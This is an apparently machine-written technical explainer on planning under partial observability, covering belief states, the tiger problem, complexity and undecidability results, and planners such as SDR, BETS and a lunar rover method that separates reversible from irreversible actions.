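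Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third square from the west is the goal, and the agent sees only whether it is on the goal. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in one of the other three squares, each equally likely, and moves east twice without seeing the goal.

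| | First square | Second square | Fourth square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0.736 |

After the first move, before the agent looks, the fourth square has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the goal has probability 1/3. If the agent then doesn't see the goal, it rules that square out and divides 0.3 by the remaining 2/3, which gives the fourth square probability 0.45. The set of possible squares never changes, as with the robot whose wheels sometimes slipped, but after two moves the agent is fairly sure that it is at the east end. In the version by Cassandra and colleagues, moves never fail, so the same two moves leave the fourth square as the only possibility.

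To choose an action, the agent compares expected rewards over the whole future. The Bellman equation is

V(b) = max over a ∈ A of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(bₐᵒ) ]

where bₐᵒ is the belief after doing a and observing o. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, as if the process might end after each step with probability 1 − γ. The equation for the doctor's plan took the worst observation, whereas this one takes an average weighted by probability.

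Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the first term gives the true expected reward, because the agent computes its belief from a correct model and the probabilities are therefore true. This answers the concern that the term rewards an agent merely for believing that it is in a good state, but only as long as the model is correct.

Listening is valuable in the equation because the beliefs it leads to have higher values, so information needs no separate term. Cassandra and colleagues describe a shortcut that ignores this benefit by choosing each action as if the state will be fully visible from the next step on. An agent that plans this way never gives up reward to gain information. In the tiger problem it would still listen at the start, but only because listening has the smallest expected penalty. If it could also wait without a penalty, it would wait forever.

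### Why the agent can forget its history

Suppose two agents have different histories but hold the same belief b, and they follow the same plan from now on. The Markov property means that the probability of each possible future depends only on the true state s and the plan. Neither agent knows s, so each averages this probability over the states, weighted by b. They get the same answer, so nothing else in their histories can improve a prediction or a decision. Statisticians call a summary of the history like b a *sufficient statistic*.

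In the tiger problem, each sound multiplies the odds that the tiger is on that side by 0.85/0.15, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of sounds heard on the left and on the right. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left has the same belief as one that has heard left, left. Kaelbling and colleagues turn the best policy into a graph with five nodes, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right. The agent only has to remember its current node, not a probability. In some other POMDPs, the best policy requires counting without limit, so no finite graph can represent it.

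### The shape of the value function

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a planner can't store a value for each one. With a finite number of steps left, it doesn't have to. A *policy tree* specifies a first action, then an action for each observation, and so on until the steps run out. If a tree is worth V_tree(s) when the true state is s, its value for an agent with belief b is

V_tree(b) = Σₛ b(s) V_tree(s)

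This is linear in b. There are finitely many trees, and the agent picks the best one for its belief, so the value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Such a function consists of flat pieces and is convex, meaning it bends upwards or stays straight.

With one action left in the tiger problem, there are three policy trees, and the value of each is a linear function of p: 110p − 100 for opening the right-hand door, 10 − 110p for opening the left-hand door, and −1 for listening. The maximum of the three falls from 10 to −1 as p goes from 0 to 0.1, stays at −1 until p = 0.9, and rises back to 10 at p = 1.

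With two actions left there are 27 trees, but only five are ever the best choice, and all five start with listening. When p is between 0.39 and 0.61, the agent should listen again whatever it hears. Between 0.61 and 0.98, it should open the right-hand door if it hears the tiger on the left and otherwise listen again. Above 0.98, it should open that door whatever it hears, because one sound can no longer change which action is best. The other two trees mirror these last two.

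The convexity of the value function reflects the value of information. An agent at p = 0.5 with one action left can expect a reward of −1. A reliable tip about where the tiger is would raise that to 10, so the tip is worth 11. With infinitely many steps, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

The number of trees grows extremely fast, reaching 14,348,907 with four actions left. Kaelbling and colleagues avoid listing them all by using an algorithm that searches for a belief at which another tree would do better than any found so far, then adds that tree. Even so, they considered the algorithm impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations. Planners for larger problems rely on sampling.

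### Actions that might be impossible

Bonet and Geffner carry the applicability rule over to beliefs with probabilities. An action is applicable if the agent could execute it in every state that has a non-zero probability:

A(b) = { a : a ∈ A(s) for every s with b(s) > 0 }

The size of the probability makes no difference. If the father is 99.9% sure that the parcel is at office 1, he still can't pick it up there under this rule.

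The rule that preconditions must be certain works badly with noisy sensors. Suppose opening the right-hand door has the precondition "the tiger is on the left". At the start, the action is excluded because p is 0.5. Every sound from the left raises p, but p never reaches 1, so the agent can never open the door, however often it listens. A precondition that is uncertain at the start needs either an observation that can establish it with certainty or an action that makes it true in every possible state.

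Many POMDPs avoid the problem by making every action executable everywhere. Kaelbling and colleagues define T for every state and every action, and the risk appears only in the reward. Their example is an agent that is fairly certain it knows the combination to a lock and tries it before looking for better information. Under the strict rule, being fairly certain would not be enough for the agent to try the combination.

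But no finite penalty exactly expresses the requirement that the agent never meet the tiger. The agent that waits for a lead of two still meets it behind about one in 33 of the doors it opens, because the rewards from the other doors more than make up for the penalty.

### A noisy sensor and a pile of eggs

Bonet and Geffner tested their planner on two problems of this kind, using the same version as for the medical problem. This version learns from simulated runs, or trials, and minimises average cost. It rounds probabilities to ten intervals to keep the number of beliefs finite, so it does not guarantee an optimal policy.

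In the first problem, an agent moves on a small grid. Its goal is in one of two places, and the other carries a high penalty. A sensor at a third place reports the goal's position correctly with probability 0.75, and its errors are independent. The agent has to decide how many readings to take before it sets off. The planner's policy had an average cost of 35.7 after one trial and 17.3 after 400. The planner's initial estimates don't account for the need for information, so it has to learn from the trials that a detour to the sensor is worthwhile. The final cost was 10.0 with a perfect sensor and 28.9 with a sensor that was right half the time. Compared with the latter, the 75% sensor reduced the cost by about 61% as much as the perfect one did.

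The second problem comes from Levesque. The agent has two bowls and a large pile of eggs, some of them bad, and needs three good eggs and no bad ones in one bowl. It can grab an egg, break it into a bowl, inspect a bowl for bad eggs without error, empty a bowl, or pour its contents into the other. The best policy is to get one good egg into the target bowl, then break each further egg into the other bowl and pour it across only if it is good. If each egg is good with probability q, the expected number of steps is

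11 + 12(1 − q)/q

The formula comes from counting actions. The first good egg takes three actions (grab, break, inspect), and the other two take four each because the agent also has to pour them across, for a total of 11. Each bad egg wastes four actions, and the agent can expect 3(1 − q)/q bad eggs before it has three good ones.

| Chance that an egg is good | First trials that reached the goal | Expected steps | Average cost after training |
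|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 79.7% | 15 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 23 | 22.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 47 | 46.1 |

Bonet and Geffner stopped any trial that was still running after 250 steps and counted it as a failure. With enough training, every trial succeeded, and the whole process took less than 80 seconds.

The set model has no bounded plan for the omelette because every egg in the pile might be bad, which makes the worst-case cost infinite. The doctor whose drug might fail had the same problem. Once the model gives each egg a probability below 1 of being bad, the expected cost is finite and the planner can compare policies.

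### A question that no algorithm can answer

An algorithm can always find the best policy for a fixed number of steps, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the time needed may grow exponentially. Without a limit on the number of steps, there may be no algorithm that finds the best policy. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. They first published this result in 1999.

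The proof covers problems in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and acts for an infinite or unspecified number of steps. Boutilier and colleagues note that the question is undecidable even when the agent observes nothing. Similar results hold for total reward (discounted or not), average reward, and avoiding certain states.

Boutilier and colleagues state that near-optimal solutions also can't be computed when rewards are discounted, but Madani and colleagues claim this in 2003 only for undiscounted problems. The narrower claim must be right. With discounting, rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the total, so a planner can get arbitrarily close to the best value by solving the problem for enough steps. It can't always determine whether the best value is exactly at a threshold or just above it.

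Conformant planning with probabilities can be undecidable even for small problems. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructs a machine with seven states that changes state at random as it reads each symbol. If the symbols are treated as actions, a string that the machine accepts with more than a given probability is a conformant plan. Whether such a string exists is undecidable, even though the machine is fixed and only the probabilities of its starting states vary. A planner that used sets of states instead of probabilities would have at most 127 non-empty belief states to check, so it would always finish.

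Some questions about POMDPs are still decidable. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) includes a proof that an algorithm can determine whether some policy can reach a goal state. The answer depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

### Where the numbers come from

The set model requires only a specification of which sounds can occur in which states. The probabilistic model also requires the 0.85, and if that figure is wrong, the agent cannot detect the error from its belief. Suppose the sounds are correct only 65% of the time. An agent that uses 0.85 still opens a door at a lead of two and expects to gain 6.7, but the chosen door is safe with a probability of only about 0.78, so the agent loses 14.7 on average.

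The model also assumes that errors are independent. If an echo makes the tiger seem to be on the wrong side, it may do so every time the agent listens. In the extreme case, the second sound only repeats the first, so the correct probability stays at 0.85, but the agent computes 0.97. It then opens a door for an average reward of −6.5.

When nobody knows the probabilities, a planner can treat all the possibilities as equally likely, as Bonet and Geffner did in the medical problem. They point out that this is not the same as planning for the worst case. For the doctor, the assumption affects only the order of the tests, because accurate tests lead to the right drug whatever the probabilities are. The agent at the doors, however, needs the probabilities because the set model gives it no plan for opening a door, and a mistake in them can lead it to open the tiger's door.

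## Planning when the possible states are too many to list

In most of the problems so far, one could write out every state by hand. A planner normally receives a much shorter description that lists the variables, the preconditions and effects of each action, and formulas for the initial states and the goal. A description with 30 yes-or-no variables represents more than a billion states.

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of planning by how much time or memory an algorithm needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a plan exists, as a function of the length n of this description.

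| What the agent faces | Complexity | What may grow with n |
|---|---|---|
| Known initial state, one outcome per action | PSPACE-complete | memory, like a power of n (the time may still be exponential) |
| Sees the whole state, several outcomes per action | EXP-complete | time, exponentially (like 2ⁿ) |
| Sees nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | memory, exponentially |
| Sees part of the state, several outcomes per action | 2-EXP-complete | time, doubly exponentially (like 2^(2ⁿ)) |

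A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it quickly, which makes it one of the hardest there. No algorithm solves every problem in 2-EXP in merely exponential time, so no planner can promise to do so under partial observability. (With probabilities and no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable.)

The result for an agent that sees nothing comes from Haslum and Jonsson's *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*. They start from the problem of deciding whether a text pattern with exponents matches every possible string, which is EXPSPACE-complete. For example, the pattern (a² or b²)² matches only aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. Exponents keep patterns short, since "a million times" takes only a few digits. They then build a planning problem in which each action feeds one letter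 to a pattern-matching machine. The machine makes choices as it reads, and the agent can't see them. The goal is that the machine has not found a match, whatever it chose, so a conformant plan is a string that the pattern doesn't match.

The number of belief states also limits how long a plan needs to be. A plan that reaches the same belief state twice can skip the steps in between, so if any plan exists, there is one with no more steps than there are sets of states, which is 2^(2ⁿ) for n variables.

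### A memory tape made of possible states

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved the result for partial observability and gave a new proof for the case without observation. His proofs use Turing machines, simple models of a computer with a tape of cells that each hold one symbol. At each step, the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, and may move the head one cell. If planning problems can imitate every such machine that uses a given amount of tape, then planning is at least as hard as any problem those machines can solve.

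A planning problem can imitate a machine with 20 tape cells by using variables for the contents of each cell. For a million cells, this would make the description as long as the tape. Rintanen's problem instead describes a single cell, the *watched cell*. Twenty yes-or-no variables are enough to give its position among 1,048,576 cells. A few more give its symbol and the machine's internal state, and another twenty give the position of the head. The agent does not know which cell is the watched one, so its initial belief state contains one state for every cell, and together these states record the whole tape.

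Suppose the tape has four cells containing 0, 1, 1, 0, and the head is on cell 2. The belief state has four members, each recording the symbol in one watched cell: "cell 1 holds 0", "cell 2 holds 1", "cell 3 holds 1" and "cell 4 holds 0". Each action performs one step of the machine and includes a claim about what the head reads, such as "read 1, write 0, move right". The precondition of this action is that the watched cell either is not under the head or contains 1. The action is applicable because this holds in all four states: the head is not on the watched cell in three of them, and the watched cell contains 1 in the fourth. Progression changes the symbol to 0 in the state that watches cell 2 and leaves the other symbols unchanged.

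An action for reading 0 would be impossible in the state that tracks cell 2, so the standard rule would exclude it. Since any cell might be the tracked one, the plan must have the correct symbol for every cell it reads. A conformant plan therefore records the whole computation correctly, and one exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Every action in this construction has a single outcome, so uncertainty about the initial state alone makes planning this hard.

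Branching adds a second source of difficulty. Some abstract machines have two kinds of branching step, one where the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts and one where it accepts only if all of them do. The and-or graph of a planning problem has both kinds too. Rintanen turns each step at which all continuations must accept into an action with several outcomes. The agent can observe the symbol just written, the direction of movement and the new internal state, but not the watched cell, and the plan branches on what it observes. By an earlier theorem, machines of this kind with exponential memory can solve exactly the problems in 2-EXP.

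If every action has only one outcome, planning with partial observability is no harder in this sense than planning with no observability, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Observations then only split belief states, as the doctor's first test split {1, 2, 3} into {1} and {2, 3}. However often the plan branches, the belief states after a given number of actions never contain more states in total than the initial belief state.

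These are worst cases, and some restrictions make the problem much easier. Haslum and Jonsson point out that limiting a conformant plan's length to some fixed power of n brings the problem back into PSPACE, because an algorithm can write down a candidate plan and check its possible executions one at a time. Another option is to start acting before computing the whole plan.

### Guess a state, plan for it, and look

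A complete conditional plan can be exponentially large. An *online* planner computes only what to do next and replans when it gets new information. Brafman and Shani present one called SDR ("sample, determinize, replan") in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*. SDR requires actions with a single outcome and sensors that are always right.

The running example is a simplified form of the *Wumpus* problem. An agent has to cross a four-by-four grid from the bottom left, (1,1), to the top right, (4,4), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. One monster is in either (2,3) or (3,2), and another is in either (3,4) or (4,3), so there are four possible initial states. The agent can enter a square only if no monster is in it. It can smell a monster from any adjacent square but cannot tell the direction.

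| State | First monster | Second monster | Stench at (1,3) | Stench at (2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2,3) | (3,4) | yes | yes |
| B | (2,3) | (4,3) | yes | yes |
| C | (3,2) | (3,4) | no | yes |
| D | (3,2) | (4,3) | no | no |

Suppose C is the true state. SDR draws a small sample of possible states, say B and D, and assumes for the moment that D is true. In both sampled states (3,4) is free, so the planner returns the route along the left and top edges, which goes north three times and then east three times. The agent carries out the first four moves and reaches (2,4). Before each action, SDR checks the precondition against every possible state, not just the sampled ones. State C is still possible and has a monster in (3,4), so the next move is not applicable. SDR adds C to the sample and plans again.

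SDR assumes D is true, which would mean no stench at (2,4), so the new plan is to smell there and then go east twice. The agent smells a stench, which rules out D and leaves A, B and C. SDR samples again, say B and C, and assumes C. The plan is now to go back to (1,3), smell there and, if there is no stench, go east three times and north once. There is none, which rules out A and B, and the agent reaches the goal. It has made ten moves and smelled twice. With a map of the monsters, it would have needed six moves.

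### A classical problem about knowledge

In each round, SDR writes a classical planning problem and gives it to FF, a standard classical planner. Palacios and Geffner developed the technique for conformant planning. For every fact p, the new problem also contains the facts "known p" and "known not-p". If both are false, the agent does not know whether p is true. The problem also contains a copy of p for each possible initial state s, which gives the value p would have now if s had been the true initial state.

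For the move into (3,4), the translated precondition is "known: no monster in (3,4)". If the square is free in every sampled state that the plan has not yet ruled out, a *merge* action adds this fact. Otherwise, a sensing action can first rule out the states that would have produced a different observation from the assumed state. FF was designed for agents that know the state, but its plan for the translated problem includes the smelling that the real agent has to do.

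Copying every fact for every initial state is feasible with four states but not with a million. Palacios and Geffner reduce the number of copies by grouping initial states whose differences don't affect a given fact. Whether (3,4) is free depends only on the second monster, so two copies of that fact are enough. Brafman and Shani report that most conformant problems need only a small number of such groups, but SDR samples states instead. In their tests, a larger sample clearly reduced the number of actions only in the Wumpus problem, and increasing it beyond eight states made no further difference there.

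A sample of states can prove that an action is unsafe, since one bad state is enough, but proving that it is safe requires the whole belief state. SDR represents the belief state implicitly, with the formula for the initial states and a list of the agent's actions and observations. To check whether a fact holds now, SDR traces the fact's negation back through the list, replacing it at each action with what must have been true beforehand. For example, tracing "the result of test 1 is positive" back through the test gives "the patient had disease 1". A logic solver then checks whether the resulting condition is consistent with the initial formula. If it is not, the fact holds in every possible state. Monsters don't move, so a condition about a monster stays the same when traced back. SDR also traces each observation back and adds the result to the formula, so the stench at (2,4) adds "there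 is a monster in (2,3) or in (3,4)".

SDR keeps its history instead of its belief state. It repeats work for each new query, but the formulas stay short because they concern only that query. Brafman and Shani compared this with a method that maintains one growing formula for the entire history. On the third of four file-searching problems, SDR took 10 seconds with its own method and 428 with the single formula. On problems in which a robot must work out its position, the two methods usually took similar times, and in one case the single formula was faster.

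### How SDR performed

The main competitor was CLG, the leading planner of this kind at the time. It also replans and translates, but it represents the whole belief state, and its plans assume that each observation will be favourable. Brafman and Shani ran each planner from 25 random initial states per problem. The table gives the average number of actions and the total time for some of the problems. "SDR-Obs" is a version of SDR that observes something unknown whenever it can.

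| Problem and size | SDR | SDR-Obs | CLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unlocked doors, 5 | 22 actions, 4 s | 18 actions, 2 s | 16 actions, 2 s |
| Finding unlocked doors, 17 | 519 actions, 1,582 s | 188 actions, 417 s | failed |
| Collecting coloured balls, 9-3 | 841 actions, 913 s | 247 actions, 246 s | 253 actions, 820 s |
| Collecting coloured balls, 9-7 | failed | 487 actions, 834 s | failed |
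| Searching folders for a file, 4 | 196 actions, 53 s | 152 actions, 35 s | 91 actions, 189 s |
| Locating oneself by walls, 17 | 45 actions, 929 s | 81 actions, 528 s | failed |
| Wumpus, 20 | 80 actions, 1,296 s | 173 actions, 773 s | 155 actions, 1,432 s |

CLG tended to find shorter plans on the problems it could solve, while SDR-Obs was usually the fastest and solved the largest problems. Bonet and Geffner's K-planner, developed at the same time, was far faster than both on the Wumpus problem, taking 16 seconds for size 20, but it works only if the hidden facts never change. It therefore cannot handle the robot that locates itself by sensing walls, because what the robot senses changes with every move.

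Brafman and Shani see part of their success as a sign that the test problems were too easy. If two sampled states are enough to plan with, the right plan can't depend much on which state is true. They therefore created harder problems.

### When a wrong step cannot be undone

One version of the Wumpus problem removes the precondition that keeps the agent out of monsters' squares, so the agent can enter one and die. SDR and its variants failed at every size tested, from 4 to 16. CLG solved all of these problems, the largest in about three minutes.

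In the original version, SDR was wrong about (3,4) in the first round, but the precondition check at (2,4) stopped the agent in time. Without the precondition, moving east is executable in every state, so the check always passes. The plan only has to work in the assumed state, so if SDR assumes D, in which the straight route is safe, the agent takes that route without smelling first. A larger sample would not fix this. According to Brafman and Shani, SDR fails in this way even with the complete belief state, because it still plans for one assumed state. CLG takes account of the other states in which the agent would die.

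In another version, the agent runs back to the start when it meets a monster. SDR solved every size of this version, and CLG solved none. SDR still walked into unsafe squares without smelling first, but each mistake now added only some extra steps.

SDR is guaranteed to need at most as many rounds as there are initial states if it uses the full belief state and the agent can always still get to a point where it knows that it has reached the goal. This is because every failed plan rules out at least the state assumed in making it. If SDR uses samples instead, the guarantee also requires the sample to grow whenever SDR finds a state missing from it.

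Planning from an assumed state gives little reason to gather information, so it can take more rounds of planning. In the guessing game Mastermind, a player has to find a hidden row of coloured pegs. If the planner assumes a particular row is correct, the shortest plan is to guess that row and confirm it. Plain SDR did this and typically eliminated one row per guess. On the middle-sized version it needed 64 actions, while SDR-Obs, which also read how many colours and positions were right, needed 27.

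### Diagrams, products and parts

SDR evaluates queries about its belief state without constructing it, while other planners construct it in a compressed form, such as a logical formula. In *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search*, the goal of the bomb problem with two packages is the formula "not armed", which stands for eight states.

MBP represents belief states as binary decision diagrams. Each decision node tests one variable and has an arrow for each possible value, and branches that would continue in the same way share their remaining nodes. Suppose an agent knows only that an even number of 20 squares are dirty. There are 524,288 such states, but the diagram needs only 39 decision nodes, because the rest of each branch depends only on whether the count of dirty squares so far is even or odd.

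The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose there are ten pairs of variables, and the two members of each pair are always equal. If the questions cover each pair in turn, the diagram needs 30 of them. If they cover all the first members before any of the second, the diagram has to keep track of ten answers at once and needs 3,069 questions. *Compact Belief State Representation for Task Planning* (Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale, 2020) points out that a good order depends on which states the search will reach, and this isn't known in advance.

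Ordinary decision diagrams also cannot store probabilities. Suppose one of three variables is fixed, and the four combinations of the other two have probabilities of 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. The diagram only tests the fixed variable, so the four probabilities are lost. Safronov and colleagues, who give this example, instead use a graph with two operations. "And" combines independent parts by multiplying their probabilities, and "or" lists alternatives. The four probabilities then follow from 0.4 and 0.6 for one variable and 0.7 and 0.3 for the other. In general, k independent yes-or-no variables need 2k numbers instead of 2ᵏ. In simulated searches, these graphs were usually smaller than decision diagrams.

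Bonet and Geffner developed a method that tracks a belief state in parts. Each part covers only the variables relevant to one precondition, goal or observation, so the amount of computation depends on the largest part rather than the whole problem. In a large Wumpus grid, monsters that are far apart can belong to different parts. The method cannot treat the two monsters in the small example entirely separately, because the smell at (2,4) may come from either.

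### What single-variable records lose

At the extreme, tracking by parts means recording each variable separately as "true", "false" or "unknown". Haslum and Jonsson showed that this loses no information exactly when every fact is either known or independent of all the others. If the initial belief state has this form and every action preserves it, conformant planning is only PSPACE-complete.

However, links between facts arise easily. Suppose a laboratory has run the doctor's test for disease 1, but the doctor has not read the result. Both the disease and the result are unknown, but the result is positive exactly when the patient has the disease. If the belief state marks each one separately as "unknown", it loses this link, and the doctor learns nothing about the patient from reading the result.

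*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cells, each of which may hold a hidden object. One agent has the belief state {01, 10} and another has {00, 11}, where 1 means a full cell and 0 an empty one. Each agent considers its two possibilities equally likely.

| | {01, 10} | {00, 11} | One record per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given cell is full | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
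| Probability that both are full | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The second cell, if the first is empty | full | empty | unknown |

Suppose one agent knows that exactly one of two cells is full, and another knows that the cells are either both full or both empty. Each agent considers its two possibilities equally likely, so both record a probability of one half for each cell. An action that succeeds only when both cells are full never succeeds for the first agent and succeeds half the time for the second. A planner that treats the cells as independent predicts success a quarter of the time, which is wrong for both agents.

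The same loss would have made the agent in the Wumpus grid take some extra steps. After it smelled a monster at (2,4), its belief state was {A, B, C}. The agent did not yet know where either monster was, so separate records would have added state D back. The agent could then have worked out from the clean air at (1,3) where the first monster was, but not the second, so it would have had to return to (2,4) and smell again.

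### Sampled beliefs that wear out

A set of sampled states, or *particles*, keeps the links between variables because each particle is a complete state, and it also works with probabilities. To update the set, a planner simulates the action from every particle and weights each resulting state by how likely the observation would be in that state. When a few particles have most of the weight, the planner duplicates them and discards the rest.

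This step can never produce a state that was not already in the set. After many updates, the set may consist of copies of a few states, which researchers call *impoverishment*. The problem gets worse with more variables. If a rover must determine which of 20 rocks are good, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and 256 particles cover at most about 0.02% of them. SDR avoids this problem because it draws new samples from a formula that still describes every possible state.

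BETS, a planner by Solinas and colleagues, also draws fresh samples, but from a neural network. It stores each belief as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. An encoder network turns a weighted set of particles into an embedding, and a generator network turns an embedding back into particles. For each action and observation, BETS generates new particles, simulates the action, weights the results by the observation and encodes them again. Errors can still occur, but duplicate particles do not build up from step to step.

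BETS searches a tree with an embedding at every node. At the current belief, it tries every action from the same sampled state with the same random numbers, so that no action looks better merely because of a lucky draw. Deeper in the tree, a policy network suggests actions, and a value network estimates the future reward where the search stops. Both networks receive the embedding, so they can treat {01, 10} and {00, 11} differently if the two have different embeddings.

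To capture how variables depend on each other, part of the BETS encoder averages a joint feature of every pair of variables over the particles. The simplest such feature is the product of the two values, which averages 0 over {01, 10} and 1/2 over {00, 11}. Pairwise features can miss dependencies among three or more variables. In {000, 011, 101, 110}, any two variables appear independent, although together they determine the third. BETS also has a general summary of the particles, which may catch such patterns but has to learn to do so.

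The training uses a simulator that reveals the true state after each step. Given everything the agent has done and seen, this state is a random draw from the correct belief, so a model that learns to assign it high probability also learns to approximate the belief.

### Rocks, lights and ghosts

Solinas and colleagues tested BETS on three problems, with two versions of each. In RockSample, a rover collects good rocks using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. In LightDark, an agent on a line has to stop near a certain point but can locate itself well only near a light. In PocMan, the agent collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts that it can see only along straight corridors or hear only when they are nearby. BetaZero, the closest competitor, also learns policy and value networks, but its networks receive only the mean and standard deviation of a particle set's features.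 The last column gives the best result from three planners that don't learn. All figures are average total rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

| Problem | BETS | BETS, policy network only | BetaZero | Best without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 20.8 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| RockSample, 20 rocks | 15.0 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| LightDark, light at 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
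| LightDark, light at 10 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 3.2 |
| PocMan, medium maze | 78.1 | 72.4 | 40.9 | 54.2 |
| PocMan, large maze | 79.0 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 60.5 |

Links between variables explain only part of BETS's gain over BetaZero. The rocks are independent of each other, so keeping a separate probability for each loses no information, and Solinas and colleagues attribute the difference with 20 rocks to impoverished particle sets. With 20 rocks, the planners without learning also lacked the problem-specific estimates that had helped them with 15. In LightDark the hidden state is a single number, which particles represent well, and BETS has no advantage.

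The ghosts are a better test because their positions and directions depend on each other, and a ghost that may be in either of two corridors has an average position between them, where it cannot be. To isolate the effect of these dependencies, Solinas and colleagues removed the part of the encoder that handles pairs and doubled the size of the general summary. On the medium maze, this version earned less reward and cleared the maze less than half as often. In a separate test, value networks predicted future rewards better from embeddings than from the means and variances of a set with 16 times as many particles. Both experiments used only the medium maze, so they don't show how much pairs matter in other problems.

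Search in the large maze takes about 2.3 seconds per decision on a single graphics card, compared with 24 milliseconds for the policy network alone. BETS also needs new training for every problem. An observation that fits almost none of the generated particles can destroy the belief beyond recovery, though Solinas and colleagues say this happens only in extreme cases, such as a very precise observation made from a belief unlike any in training.

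## A maintenance rover on the Moon: what the agent is still assumed to know

The example assumes that the father's parcel is at one of two post offices. On a real errand, it might still be in a delivery van, and his belief state would then be wrong from the start. A belief state represents what an agent doesn't know, but a planner has to take other things for granted to use it.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies four such assumptions that fail for a robot maintaining an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. In one of the paper's missions, a power unit has shut down, and resetting its breaker doesn't help because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is faulty too. The only working modules are in units that are still switched on. Pulling one out ruins its connector for good, so the rover needs permission from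 Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

| Standard assumption | What happens at the base | What Huang and colleagues change |
|---|---|---|
| The initial belief state contains the true state | The inventory lists a spare that does not work | Only surveyed facts count as knowledge, and the inventory supplies guesses |
| Each action has a fixed outcome | A grasp or a reset fails, perhaps without any sign | Measurements after each action verify an effect, refute it or leave it open |
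| Sensing takes no time | Permission takes minutes, and Earth sets | Every observation has a cost and a latest starting time |
| No mistake is permanent | Removing a module from a live unit ruins the connector | Irreversible actions have a stricter rule |

### Two rules for acting

The rover keeps a record that marks each of about 360 facts as true, false or unknown. The record omits the links between facts, but it is easy to update. It starts with surveyed facts, such as the positions of the units and the routes between them, but not the inventory. The planner, a language model, receives the inventory as a list of guesses. No statement in the planner's output can change the record.

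After each action, the rover checks the result with its own instruments. To judge whether it has picked something up, for example, it measures how far the gripper has closed, how far the arm has lifted and how the camera image has moved. If the measurements are inconclusive, the rover treats the affected fact as unknown, even if it knew that fact before acting.

Huang and colleagues call their method *asymmetric knowledge-level replanning* (AKR). The rover may try a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false. This rule treats the action as an attempt, like the father asking for his parcel at the counter. If a precondition is false, the action stops without changing anything, so a wrong guess only wastes time. The rover may perform an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true, which is the standard applicability rule.

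An action is irreversible if no sequence of reversible actions can restore the earlier state. The rover has two irreversible actions: removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination.

Whether Earth permits an action is another hidden fact, and the rover can learn it only by asking. A request takes 308.5 seconds, of which the flight controllers need 300, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must ask within the first 616.5. Reading a serial number takes 5.7 seconds and has no deadline. When the planner proposes an irreversible action with unknown preconditions, the rover looks for the quickest set of observations that would show in time whether each one holds. If there is none, it stops and reports which action is blocked. Huang and colleagues prove that no policy that obeys the strict rule could then perform this action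 during the rest of the mission, provided every other fact has a sensor without a deadline.

During the repair, the rover sends its request to Earth and, while it waits, takes the failed module out of the dead unit, since it can undo that step. It removes the good module only after Earth agrees.

The main safety result is that the rover never performs an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof is by induction. At the start, everything in the record is true. The rover records a true value after each conclusive measurement and "unknown" after an inconclusive one, and facts that an action doesn't affect stay the same in the world and in the record. The record therefore never contains a false entry, so any precondition the rover knows to be true is true.

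### What the tests showed

Huang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. In the full version, a physics simulator modelled the rover and a language model planned. A simpler version replaced the language model with a search algorithm and ran many thousands of trials. They compared AKR with methods that apply a single rule to every action, either the strict rule, as the K-replanner does, or the loose rule. A "harmful" action here is an irreversible one performed with a false precondition.

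| | Strict rule only | AKR | Loose rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a harmful action (simple version, perfect sensors) | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Successful runs (full version) | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time relative to the fastest successful run | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Median number of physical actions | 32 | 24 | 21 |

AKR was as safe as the strict rule and took much less time. Under the strict rule, the rover made 21 extra checks before reversible actions. Sensing for these checks took only 68.6 seconds in total, but the rover performed more physical actions around them.

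The strict rule could also leave the rover stuck. Reading a serial plate requires an empty gripper, so a rover holding an unidentified item can't read one. Under the strict rule, it also can't put the item down until it knows that a shelf is free, and it may have to read a plate to find that out. AKR lets it try the shelf without first knowing whether it is free.

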